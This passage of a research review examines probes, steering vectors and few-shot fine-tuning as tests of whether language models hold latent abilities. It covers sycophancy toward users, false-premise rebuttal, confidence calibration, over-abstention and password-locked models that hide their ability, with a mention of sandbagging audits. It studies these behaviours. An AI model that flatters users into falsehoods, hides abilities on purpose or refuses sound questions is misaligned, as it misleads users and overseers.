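and a low value means that a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

Comparing probes with control probes can overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes seemed to recover the colours of objects from six models, with the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. But the control probes did as well or better on all six. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by learning the list. In one of the models, probes for the first letter of a word did much better than the control, at 91% against 35%.

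However, selectivity doesn't perfectly isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were used on a model with random weights. If the probes had done all the memorising, accuracy shouldn't have depended on the model.

Control tasks don't remove the separate problem of surface cues. Activations encode the text the model has read, so a probe can use any wording that correlates with the label. One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In the logic task where a small model always answered YES, Villuri and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.759 from word overlap and 0.642 from a separate text encoder, against 0.964 for the probe. The probe was also close to chance in the first four layers and improved through the middle of the network, as expected if the model computes the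 verdict gradually across layers.

The correctness labels can also be misleading. Researchers often grade free-form answers with a simple rule, such as whether the reply contains the expected name. Longer replies are more likely to contain it, so a probe could score well by detecting length. Villuri and colleagues found that rule-based labels can create an apparent signal of correctness that persists even when they test the probe on new kinds of problems.

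A probe may also detect something other than what its label says. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a probe that detects when a supplied document conflicts with what the model learned in training, which could be useful for missed contradictions. Its training data pairs facts with edited versions of them, but the edited versions are also false, so the probe may be detecting false or odd statements rather than a conflict between two sources.

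The early studies meet these objections only in part. Orgad and colleagues graded most of their datasets with the kind of rules that Villuri and colleagues criticise. Gekhman and colleagues meet the objections better, since they used a language model as the grader, had people check its judgements, and kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. Neither study's main results include a text-only classifier. Both compare the probe with output probabilities, which matters because in the logic task the output scores alone gave most of the probe's advantage over the stated answers.

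### Probing sycophancy in models that know the answer

Sycophancy is a convenient test case because researchers can first establish that a model knows the answer, and then have a user dispute it.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) kept a question only if, under a neutral prompt, the model gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other answer and produced it in at least 80% of 50 samples. In some examples, a user makes a false claim such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and the reply either repeats or corrects it, with or without flattery such as "You are brilliant". In others, the claim is correct, so agreeing is the right response.

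The probe for each behaviour was a direction v, the average activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that don't. The dot product of v with a new activation measures how strongly that activation points along v. Because no weights are fitted, this probe has less room to memorise its examples than one trained in the usual way.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, at 0.07, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was above 0.97. Praise had its own direction throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

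The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement may not represent deference. Both repeat the user's claim and differ only in whether it is true, so the direction could encode only "this statement is false". Either way, the model distinguishes a false answer from a true one while processing a reply that endorses the false one, which suggests that the knowledge remains available. But Vennemeyer and colleagues built the replies from templates, and on these easy questions the model almost never agreed with a false claim when writing its own replies. The probing results therefore show how the model represents a sycophantic reply, but may not explain how it comes to write one.

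Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied two models that give in to pushback, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models questions about common misconceptions and then objected with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of all questions and stayed correct on 31%.

The probes covered three parts of the network: the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to; the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately; and the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A probe of Gemma's residual stream identified sycophantic replies with 99.6% accuracy. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal, and these attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own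 apology.

The 99.6% probably largely reflects surface cues. A keyword search could distinguish the two replies in Genadi and colleagues' example pair, where the sycophantic one starts with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and the other starts with "I understand your doubt, but actually".

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) does compare probes with text-only classifiers, using four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A user builds up emotional pressure over several turns, then suggests a wrong answer to a school science question. In one conversation, the user says their grandmother lost her village to a tsunami, then wrongly proposes "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about tectonic plates. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. This filter is looser than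 the previous one, but a model guessing among four options would pass it on only about 2% of questions.

To find where the reasoning went wrong, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the tsunami conversation, the model favoured the correct answer until it mentioned the destroyed village. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's then fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

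Probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that had committed the model to the right answer with 74 to 85% accuracy. The comparison with text-only classifiers, which used a lower threshold of 20 points, gave mixed results:

| Model | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
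| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Only the Llama model clearly passes. Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the information in a part of the network that the probe doesn't read, but the simpler explanation is that the probe detected only the wording.

Duszenko also proposes that a sycophantic model actively suppresses the correct answer, and that this suppression leaves a trace, because sycophantic anchors were easier to tell from neutral sentences than correct anchors were, by 13.5 points in the Llama model and 3 to 6 points in the others. The experiments don't test this directly, and they don't show that the correct answer is still represented after the anchor. The model's own reasoning may instead have led it to abandon the correct answer, since 41% of the anchors in the Llama model were plausible-sounding but wrong arguments. Probing for the correct answer after the anchor could test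 the idea.

A probe trained to detect one kind of sycophancy may not detect another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes on cases where models gave in on facts and tested them on cases where models gave in on opinions. The AUROC on opinions was 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe trained on opinions reached 0.92. Baez and colleagues matched the examples for length, number of turns and the wording of the user's objection, but accept that subtler differences between the datasets probably remain.

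### Steering as a causal test

A probe shows only a correlation between activations and a label. Steering tests for a causal effect by changing the activations to

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction found by a probe or a difference of averages, and α sets the strength and sign. If the behaviour changes in the predicted way, and a random vector of similar size doesn't have the same effect, the direction has some influence on what the model does.

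Steering can also provide evidence about abilities. The researcher adds the same vector whatever the user has claimed, so the vector contains no information about which claims are false. If a steered model starts to reject false claims while still accepting true ones, the model itself must be telling them apart. If it rejects more of both, the vector may only have lowered the model's threshold for rejecting claims, as a prompt to doubt everything would.

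Vennemeyer and colleagues first made an accurate model, Qwen3-30B, more sycophantic by steering it along the direction for sycophantic agreement. This changed that behaviour by 16.6 points on average across layers, while no other behaviour changed by more than about 1 point on average. On a harder set of questions, the model already agreed with users' misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, and steering against sycophancy reduced this only to 45.3%. This small effect was still specific, since agreement with true claims hardly changed.

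Genadi and colleagues compared steering in different parts of the network. They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the user objected.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
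| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |

Steering the attention heads gave the best results in both models, while steering the residual stream gave poor ones, even though its probe scored 99.6%. Nonlinear probes found a strong signal in more of Gemma's heads than linear probes did. But steering with the nonlinear probes lowered accuracy after the objection from 36.0% to 32.9%, while steering with the linear ones raised it to 45.7%. So the parts of a network where a probe works best aren't necessarily the parts that control the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly found that some kinds of sycophancy have clearly separable representations but no identifiable set of attention heads that produces them.

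In Llama, a random vector also lowered the sycophancy rate by 9 points, so about a third of the 27-point improvement might have come from disturbing the heads in almost any way. In Gemma the improvement is small. The reported percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean a drop from 35 reversals to 31.

The same steering vector made the models defend correct answers without making them stubborn about incorrect ones. By a rough calculation from the published rates, Llama's harmful reversals fell from about 27 to 13 per 100 questions, while its helpful corrections hardly changed, going from 12 to 11. Gemma's harmful reversals fell from 21 to 19, and its corrections rose from 12 to 18. Models that had merely become stubborn would have kept their wrong answers too, so these results are fairly good evidence that the models had an ability they weren't using.

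Steering still leaves some questions open because a strong vector can push activations into a range that the model never reaches in ordinary use. When Genadi and colleagues steered several MLP layers at once, the models often produced gibberish. A vector that changes a behaviour may also work through a different mechanism from the one that normally produces it.

### The dual-stance study

A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy might reduce agreement of every kind. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by having users take opposite sides of 25 topics in separate conversations, so that each claim had its opposite as a matched control. The topics ranged from matters of taste, such as cats or dogs, to settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth. The prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend having a casual conversation, give its genuine opinion, and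 answer YES or NO before explaining.

Testing both sides of a topic helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it disagreed about as often when a user said the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference. On seven other topics, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, with an average agreement of 93%. That average fell to 5% under a neutral prompt with no persona and to 2% under a prompt that asked for an expert's honest assessment.

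This kind of sycophancy is therefore a disposition that the casual prompt brings out. But six of the seven topics were matters of taste or opinion, so the model had no correct answer to withhold. The casual prompt also asked for an opinion instead of a balanced analysis. On settled facts, the model agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time even in casual conversation. The drop from 93% to 5% shows how much framing affects agreement, but it is weak evidence about whether a model that endorses a falsehood can recognize it as false.

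Buchan then computed a steering vector at layer 8 by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. At the strength used in the main test, the vector reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with true claims, by 14 or 20% depending on the analysis. The model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round, that the moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism. A test that used only false claims about each factual topic would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected those claims.

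The side effect depended on the prompt. At half the strength, the vector reduced agreement with true claims from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual one. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the choice of items, because agreement was only 78% in a separate test at the same strength with the casual prompt.

Buchan concludes that the vector carries a general signal to disagree, which affects some kinds of agreement more than others. The lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted the effect of steering well, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. The real vector produced a gap of 75 points between sycophantic and factual agreement, compared with 7 for a random vector.

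A shifted threshold could explain much of this. The vector may lower the margin for YES on every claim but flip only the answers that were close to the threshold. Buchan argues against a uniform effect, noting that both groups started with similar agreement rates (93% and 96%). But groups with rates so close to 100% can have very different margins, which the study doesn't report.

Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in different regions, with a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Yet the steering vector pointed about equally towards both regions. Buchan describes the difference as readable from the activations but not "writable" through them. But the difference may reflect subject matter, because nearly all the sycophantic topics concerned tastes and opinions, while the factual ones concerned things like vaccines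 and the moon landing.

The result seems to conflict with the selective effects that Vennemeyer and colleagues report, but the two studies built their vectors differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, and their steering began to work at around layer 20. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, at an early layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement almost indistinguishable in early layers, so a vector taken from there was unlikely to target only one of them. Buchan doesn't claim that better methods would fail the same test. The study also can't show whether the side effect occurs in other models, because the vector barely reduced sycophancy in Mistral-7B, the only other model Buchan steered.

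*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from steering a Qwen model with vectors for two personas, a sceptic and a judge. Both vectors reduced sycophancy, and the model still gave the correct fact for all eight true and all eight false claims in a follow-up test. But the model also got all 16 right when steered with a standard anti-sycophancy vector. The test checked only whether the correct fact appeared in the reply, so it could easily have missed a drop in agreement as large as the one Buchan found.

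## Evidence from fine-tuning on a few examples

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could add a new ability. But if the training was too slight to teach the ability, the result can still be evidence that the model already had it. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a few hundred questions with false premises, about things like the sun's eyes and Edison's software, each paired with a correction. Suppose this leads it to object to a question about tigers' eggs. None of the examples mentioned how tigers reproduce, so the model must have learned that in pre-training.

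### How little training is too little

The tiger example is better evidence that the model already had the relevant fact stored than that it already had the skill to object to a false assumption. Objecting also requires comparing the question's assumption with the stored fact, and the fine-tuning examples may have taught the model to do that. Checking whether the thing has the property, and saying so if it doesn't, is a short procedure that a capable model might learn quickly.

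Researchers have not agreed on how few examples are too few to teach a model an ability. Ideally, they would fine-tune a model that lacks the ability on the same examples and see how well it learns. A network with random weights is a poor choice because it can't read English either. A smaller model from the same family is better, though small models also tend to learn more slowly. Researchers can also try to measure how much information the training added.

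The inference also depends on how much the test questions differ from the training questions. New questions by the same writers share their habits of phrasing, so a model could do well by recognising those habits. Success on a new subject, a new answer format or a different task is stronger evidence that the model has the ability. Failure on very different questions is harder to interpret, since the model may have a real ability that works only on some kinds of question.

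### Training models to rebut false premises

Hu and colleagues set aside 1,187 of their false-premise questions for training, each with its matched control. They trained models to write "tricky question" followed by an explanation of the error, or "true question" followed by an answer. The table shows the results for MACAW, the model that had said tigers lay eggs. The false-alarm rates on matched controls are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

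| Training | False premises detected | False alarms, matched controls | False alarms, ordinary science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 1% | 0% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23% | 23.9% |
| 256 pairs plus ordinary questions | 72.1% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 15% | 12.6% |
| 1,187 pairs plus ordinary questions | 85.6% | 12% | 1.4% |

After fine-tuning on 256 pairs, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on matched controls grew from about 8 points to 58, so the training did more than make the model flag problems more often. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and that the examples activated it.

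MACAW's answers about tigers fit this conclusion. After training, it replied that tigers don't lay eggs, and it also correctly answered the direct question of whether they do, which it had previously got wrong. Its earlier "yes" was therefore weak evidence that it lacked the fact. But this is only one item, and the trained model may just have become more likely to say no.

Some of the best evidence in the study comes from prompting GPT-3 without changing its weights. With no examples in its prompt, one version labeled 98.5% of the false-premise questions tricky, but also about 92% of the sound ones. Adding two example pairs to the prompt reduced the false-alarm rate to about 38%, while the detection rate fell only to 87.9%. The examples seem to have shown GPT-3 what the researchers meant by a tricky question, since two pairs can hardly have taught it which things have which properties.

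Other results suggest that the larger training sets taught the models something beyond what the task was. MACAW's accuracy rose from 64% with 32 pairs to 79% with 256 and 87% with 1,187. If the examples had only explained the task, accuracy should have levelled off once the model understood it. Hu and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the remaining errors come from missing knowledge or something else.

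The training also made MACAW worse at ordinary science questions. A score for how closely its answers matched the reference answers fell from 55 to 24 after training on 256 pairs. Mixing in ordinary questions raised the score only to 30, or to 49 with the full training set.

### When training teaches a surface cue

Mixing in ordinary questions nearly eliminated false alarms on them, but MACAW still rejected 12 to 16% of the matched controls. The controls may be harder, but the model may also have learned to recognise the ordinary questions by their style, since they came from a different collection and always had sound premises.

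In a later study, Wang and colleagues found that the same recipe can make a model reject true assumptions along with false ones. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model on questions about cancer. Before training, the model rebutted about 1% of the false premises in these questions. Afterwards it rebutted 89%, but it also "corrected" every sound question.

The training data may explain this result. The cancer collection had no reference answers for its sound questions, so Wang and colleagues took sound training questions from the science collection that Hu and colleagues had used. Every training question from the cancer collection therefore had a false premise, and a model could get them all right by objecting whenever the subject was cancer. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the result well. Hu and colleagues' matched controls made this shortcut much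 harder.

Even a model that has learned to compare questions with its own knowledge can reject premises that are true. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about additions to the video game Minecraft that appeared after the cut-off date of the documents they could search. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give none. The item exists, and the right response was to say that the available information didn't cover it. When models had no documents to search, such denials made up 32.4% of their responses to unanswerable questions.

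These models had not gone through Hu and colleagues' training, but a dataset of obvious falsehoods and obvious truths would not discourage the habit, because it contains no cases in which the model should neither accept nor reject the premise. Sathyanathan and colleagues note that even models trained to identify and refute false premises still have difficulty doing so reliably.

### Training models to estimate their own accuracy

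In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, now long out of date, answer questions from many subjects, and graded the answers as right or wrong. To teach each model to estimate its confidence, they then fine-tuned it to predict the grade from the question and the answer.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error,

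ECE = Σ wₖ|pₖ − qₖ|

which is the reliability term of the Brier score with absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in place of squared ones. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.3. They also measured AUROC.

Prompting gave poor results when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Larger and more capable models were no better calibrated, and even the best of them distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the weakest fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods, and worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on 20,000. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that models must be taught to estimate their own accuracy. That conclusion is too strong for some newer models, such as gpt-oss-20b, whose stated confidence on competition maths was good without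 such training.

"Taught" is also a questionable word if training on 1,000 examples works nearly as well as training on 20,000. The examples didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the trained models must have been relying on knowledge they already had. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, even though the training data contained almost no social science. Training on multiple-choice questions helped with open-ended ones, and vice versa. The trained models also gave lower confidence to questions that had no answer.

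However, on open-ended questions, training a small network to read the model's final-layer activations worked less well than training that also adjusted the model's internal processing. Kapoor and colleagues made this adjustment with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The training may therefore have led the model to work out something that it didn't work out by default. The model could still have had an unexercised ability, but that is a weaker claim than saying that its activations already contained an accurate estimate.

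### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict its grades without assessing its answers. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to guessing how often a friend makes mistakes in each of several languages. Someone with a record of the friend's past errors could guess well by recognising which language the friend was speaking, without understanding it. Similarly, a model might learn that it usually answers questions about case law badly and questions about geography well.

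To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with other, incorrect answers but kept the original grades. The new answers gave no information about the grades, so the model could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. It did surprisingly well, about as well as the small network that used the activations as input, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Question difficulty therefore accounts for some of the improvement, and the rest comes from judging whether an answer fits its question.

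Judging an answer doesn't require self-knowledge, either. After the same kind of training, Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at telling LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones. If training had brought out LLaMA's private knowledge of its own reliability, LLaMA should have had the advantage. A simpler explanation is that both models learned to grade answers and Mistral knew more of the correct ones.

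Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tried to remove this advantage by hiding the answers. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. These accuracy figures therefore don't show that either model had learned much, and the two could have scored about equally without learning anything.

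Their other results are stronger evidence that experience with graded answers matters. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. It predicted whether Gemma3-27B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 when trained only on Gemma's answers. The improvement may partly reflect the larger amount of training data, but it shows that much of the skill of predicting one model's errors carries over to another's.

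Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. Models of similar size mostly succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the time on factual questions in their data), so a signal that predicts whether Qwen will succeed also predicts well whether Llama will. They trained probes on the activations of three models as they read each question, then looked only at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a probe of the model's own activations did better than a probe of another model's in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but on maths problems it had no advantage.

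This test exaggerates how useful the private signal is. On questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, any signal in the other model's activations about its own success predicts the wrong result for the model being tested, which handicaps the probe that reads those activations. But this handicap can only arise if the activations contain some signal specific to that model, so the result is still evidence that such signals exist. Models seem to have a little private information about whether they can recall a fact, but most of what makes trained confidence useful is also available to other models.

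Therefore, if fine-tuning reduces a model's overconfidence, that doesn't prove the model could already detect its own errors. It may have been able to recognise hard questions and bad answers in general without applying that ability to its own answers.

### Later training for confidence and abstention

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini each question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then measured how often answers with each level of consistency were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. For example, if answers that appeared in eight of ten attempts were right 60% of the time, the target would be about 60%.

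On new school maths problems, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model had improved only at judging its answers. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the look-up and trained the model to state its raw consistency, AUROC was about the same but ECE was far worse. The ranking of answers therefore came from the model's own variability, and the graded answers served to calibrate its stated confidence.

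The gains shrank on subjects outside the training data. AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions. ECE improved on the medical and legal questions but worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 on misconceptions, where a model may consistently repeat a popular error.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This did not improve their confidence ratings for single answers, and training on those ratings did not reliably improve the comparisons. If training had unlocked one general sense of confidence, practice at either task should have helped with the other. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains in GPT-4.1-mini, but it left Llama-3.1-70B worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did. These results suggest that the models learned fairly specific ways of using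 their internal signals.

Other researchers train confidence with reinforcement learning. Ordinary rewards for correct answers encourage a model to guess, because a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that also rewards calibration, using a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. With squared error as the rule, the reward can be

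R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong just to make its stated confidence accurate. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the many variants of this approach differ in where they apply the score, what target they use and how the reward reaches the tokens that state the confidence.

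Reinforcement learning may well produce better-calibrated models, but its success is weaker evidence of what a model could do beforehand. It often involves many thousands of attempts, which is enough practice to build a new skill. When a model learns from a small dataset, we can infer that it probably already had the ability, but that inference doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Researchers commonly find out which questions a model answers correctly, then train it to answer those and decline the rest. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that the resulting models may decline too often or keep making things up. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* adds that abstention often fails to carry over to new subjects. One would expect these problems if training mainly moved the model's threshold for answering, but a missing ability to recognise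 unanswerable questions could also cause them.

Later training can also weaken abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu family of models through successive stages of post-training. Overall, post-training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the stage that rewarded correct answers reduced it. A model that abstains poorly after this stage may therefore have done better earlier, which is some reason to suspect that its default behavior changed.

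*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports wider transfer from reinforcement learning that rewards both justified refusals and explanations of what is missing. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model also abstained more on kinds of questions it was not trained on. On one set of factual questions, it also wrongly refused modestly more often, so there it had become somewhat more cautious in general.

### Testing the method on models with a hidden ability

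In all these studies, researchers have to guess whether the ability was there before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to do their best work when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, so they knew the ability was there. A researcher without the password sees only the weak performance. They could then fine-tune the model without using the password and measure how much of the hidden performance returned.

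A single good demonstration often restored most of the model's ability to write code and solve maths problems, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. This may be because a full solution gives the model far more to learn from than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorise. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how much each one contains.

Training on one area of maths also restored performance in the others, and when a model was locked on both code and maths, examples of one helped unlock the other. Hidden abilities often came back even when each subject had its own password. The inference from fine-tuning depends on this transfer, because a model that only copied its examples would not have improved on the other subjects. However, training on a subject that had not been part of the locking was not very effective.

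These experiments show how reliably fine-tuning finds an ability that a model already has. Researchers would also need to know how often it makes a model appear to have an ability it lacks. They could test this by giving the same demonstrations to a model that never had the ability, much as Villuri and colleagues tested their probes on a task that their smallest model couldn't do. Without this comparison, researchers can't conclude from success with password-locked models that every rapid improvement is elicitation.

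### When poor examples hide an ability

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an existing ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations written by Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below the level of their hidden ability. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. A researcher who saw performance level off might easily conclude that the model had reached its limit, when it had only learned to imitate Llama 7B's mistakes.

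Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can also fail to recover an ability. In one task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training on reference explanations left a large performance gap, apparently because they were hard for the model to imitate. Training on explanations the unlocked model had produced nearly closed the gap. So when fine-tuning fails, it is worth trying examples closer to the model's own style before concluding that the ability is missing.

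Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked models generate many solutions and rewarded the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code, where the locked model's weak attempts were sometimes right. It worked much less well in maths, because there is almost nothing to reward when a model almost never produces a correct solution.

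This matters for epistemic abilities because good examples are hard to write. Annotators can easily explain that the sun has no eyes, but they need expertise and some agreement about the right answer to show a model how much to trust a disputed medical trial. If the examples reward confidently dismissing every weak study, a model with better judgement may learn not to use it.

### Why planted abilities may differ from natural defaults

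With a password, the model follows a simple rule and performs well only when the password is present. Ordinary defaults have no such clear boundary. A model may accept a false claim because of a combination of the user's tone, the format of the request and a realistic but misleading detail, and fine-tuning on a few examples may not undo all of these influences.

The planted ability is also unusually easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues generally trained their models to do the task well when building the lock, so the models had practised it recently and thoroughly. A chat model may have learned enough to criticise a source but had little practice at doing so.

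How the lock was made also matters. In a small experiment with simple number functions, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. Habits that a model forms in pre-training, such as answering a "how many" question with a number, may likewise be harder to change than a lock added by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

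Finally, a password-locked model always receives an explicit task, so it never has to recognise when a check is needed. Recovering a hidden coding skill with one demonstration is therefore only indirect evidence that a few examples would bring out the ability to recognise when to check.

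## Measuring whether training taught an ability or drew it out

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much training adds, because an example's effect depends on what it contains and on the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models took far fewer worked solutions than one-letter answers to unlock. Training on a correct label changes almost nothing if the model already gave that label a probability of 99%, but it can change a great deal if the probability was 1%.

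Researchers can also count the weights that training changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, with the rest fixed, closed up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit weights take up 200 bytes, which isn't much room for a new ability. But the number of weights only sets an upper limit on what training can store, and training may store much less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning stored at most 3.95 bits per weight.

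### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Information theory provides a more direct measure. If two people share a model that assigns probability p to the correct label, one can send the label to the other in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 99% takes about 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine that Alice has a set of training questions with their labels, while Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of a model. Alice sends the first label, coded with the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. She then sends the second label using the updated model, and so on. By the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The total cost is the minimum description length,

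MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ is the cost in bits of label yᵢ for question xᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples.

Part of this cost has nothing to do with learning, since even the trained model can't predict every label perfectly. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what n new examples would cost under the final weights θ*. The result is the excess description length,

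EDL = MDL − n · L(θ*)

where L(θ*) is the average cost per example on held-out data. Alice had to send these extra bits while the model was learning, but she wouldn't have to send them again for new examples, because the trained weights now do that work. In this sense the model has absorbed them. Memorised labels don't count, because they don't help to predict new ones. If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero.

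Suppose two models learn to judge whether a question has a false premise, each from 100 examples. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per example, the same as random guessing, and end at 0.2 bits. The first model reaches 0.2 bits after 10 examples, so encoding its labels during training takes 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.2 = 28 bits. Encoding the labels of 100 new examples with the trained model would take 20 bits, so its EDL is 28 − 20 = 8 bits. The second model improves steadily and averages 0.6 bits per example, so its EDL is 60 − 20 = 40 bits. Both models saw the same number of examples and ended up equally good, but the first absorbed only a fifth as much information, as we would expect if it already had most of the ability.

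### What teaching and elicitation should look like

Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to show how EDL should grow when a model learns something new. A task consists of K separate concepts, and each training example illustrates one of them at random. A concept costs Δ more bits per example until the model has seen it once. After n examples, the expected EDL is about

KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

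With 100 concepts and a Δ of 1 bit, the formula gives these values:

| Examples | Concepts seen | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39% | 9 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 83% | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 100 | 0.10 |

After 10 examples, the model has learned little that helps with a new question, because the question will probably involve a concept it hasn't seen. EDL per example rises as the model covers more of the task. It peaks at about 1,790 examples and then falls, because most further examples repeat what the model already knows.

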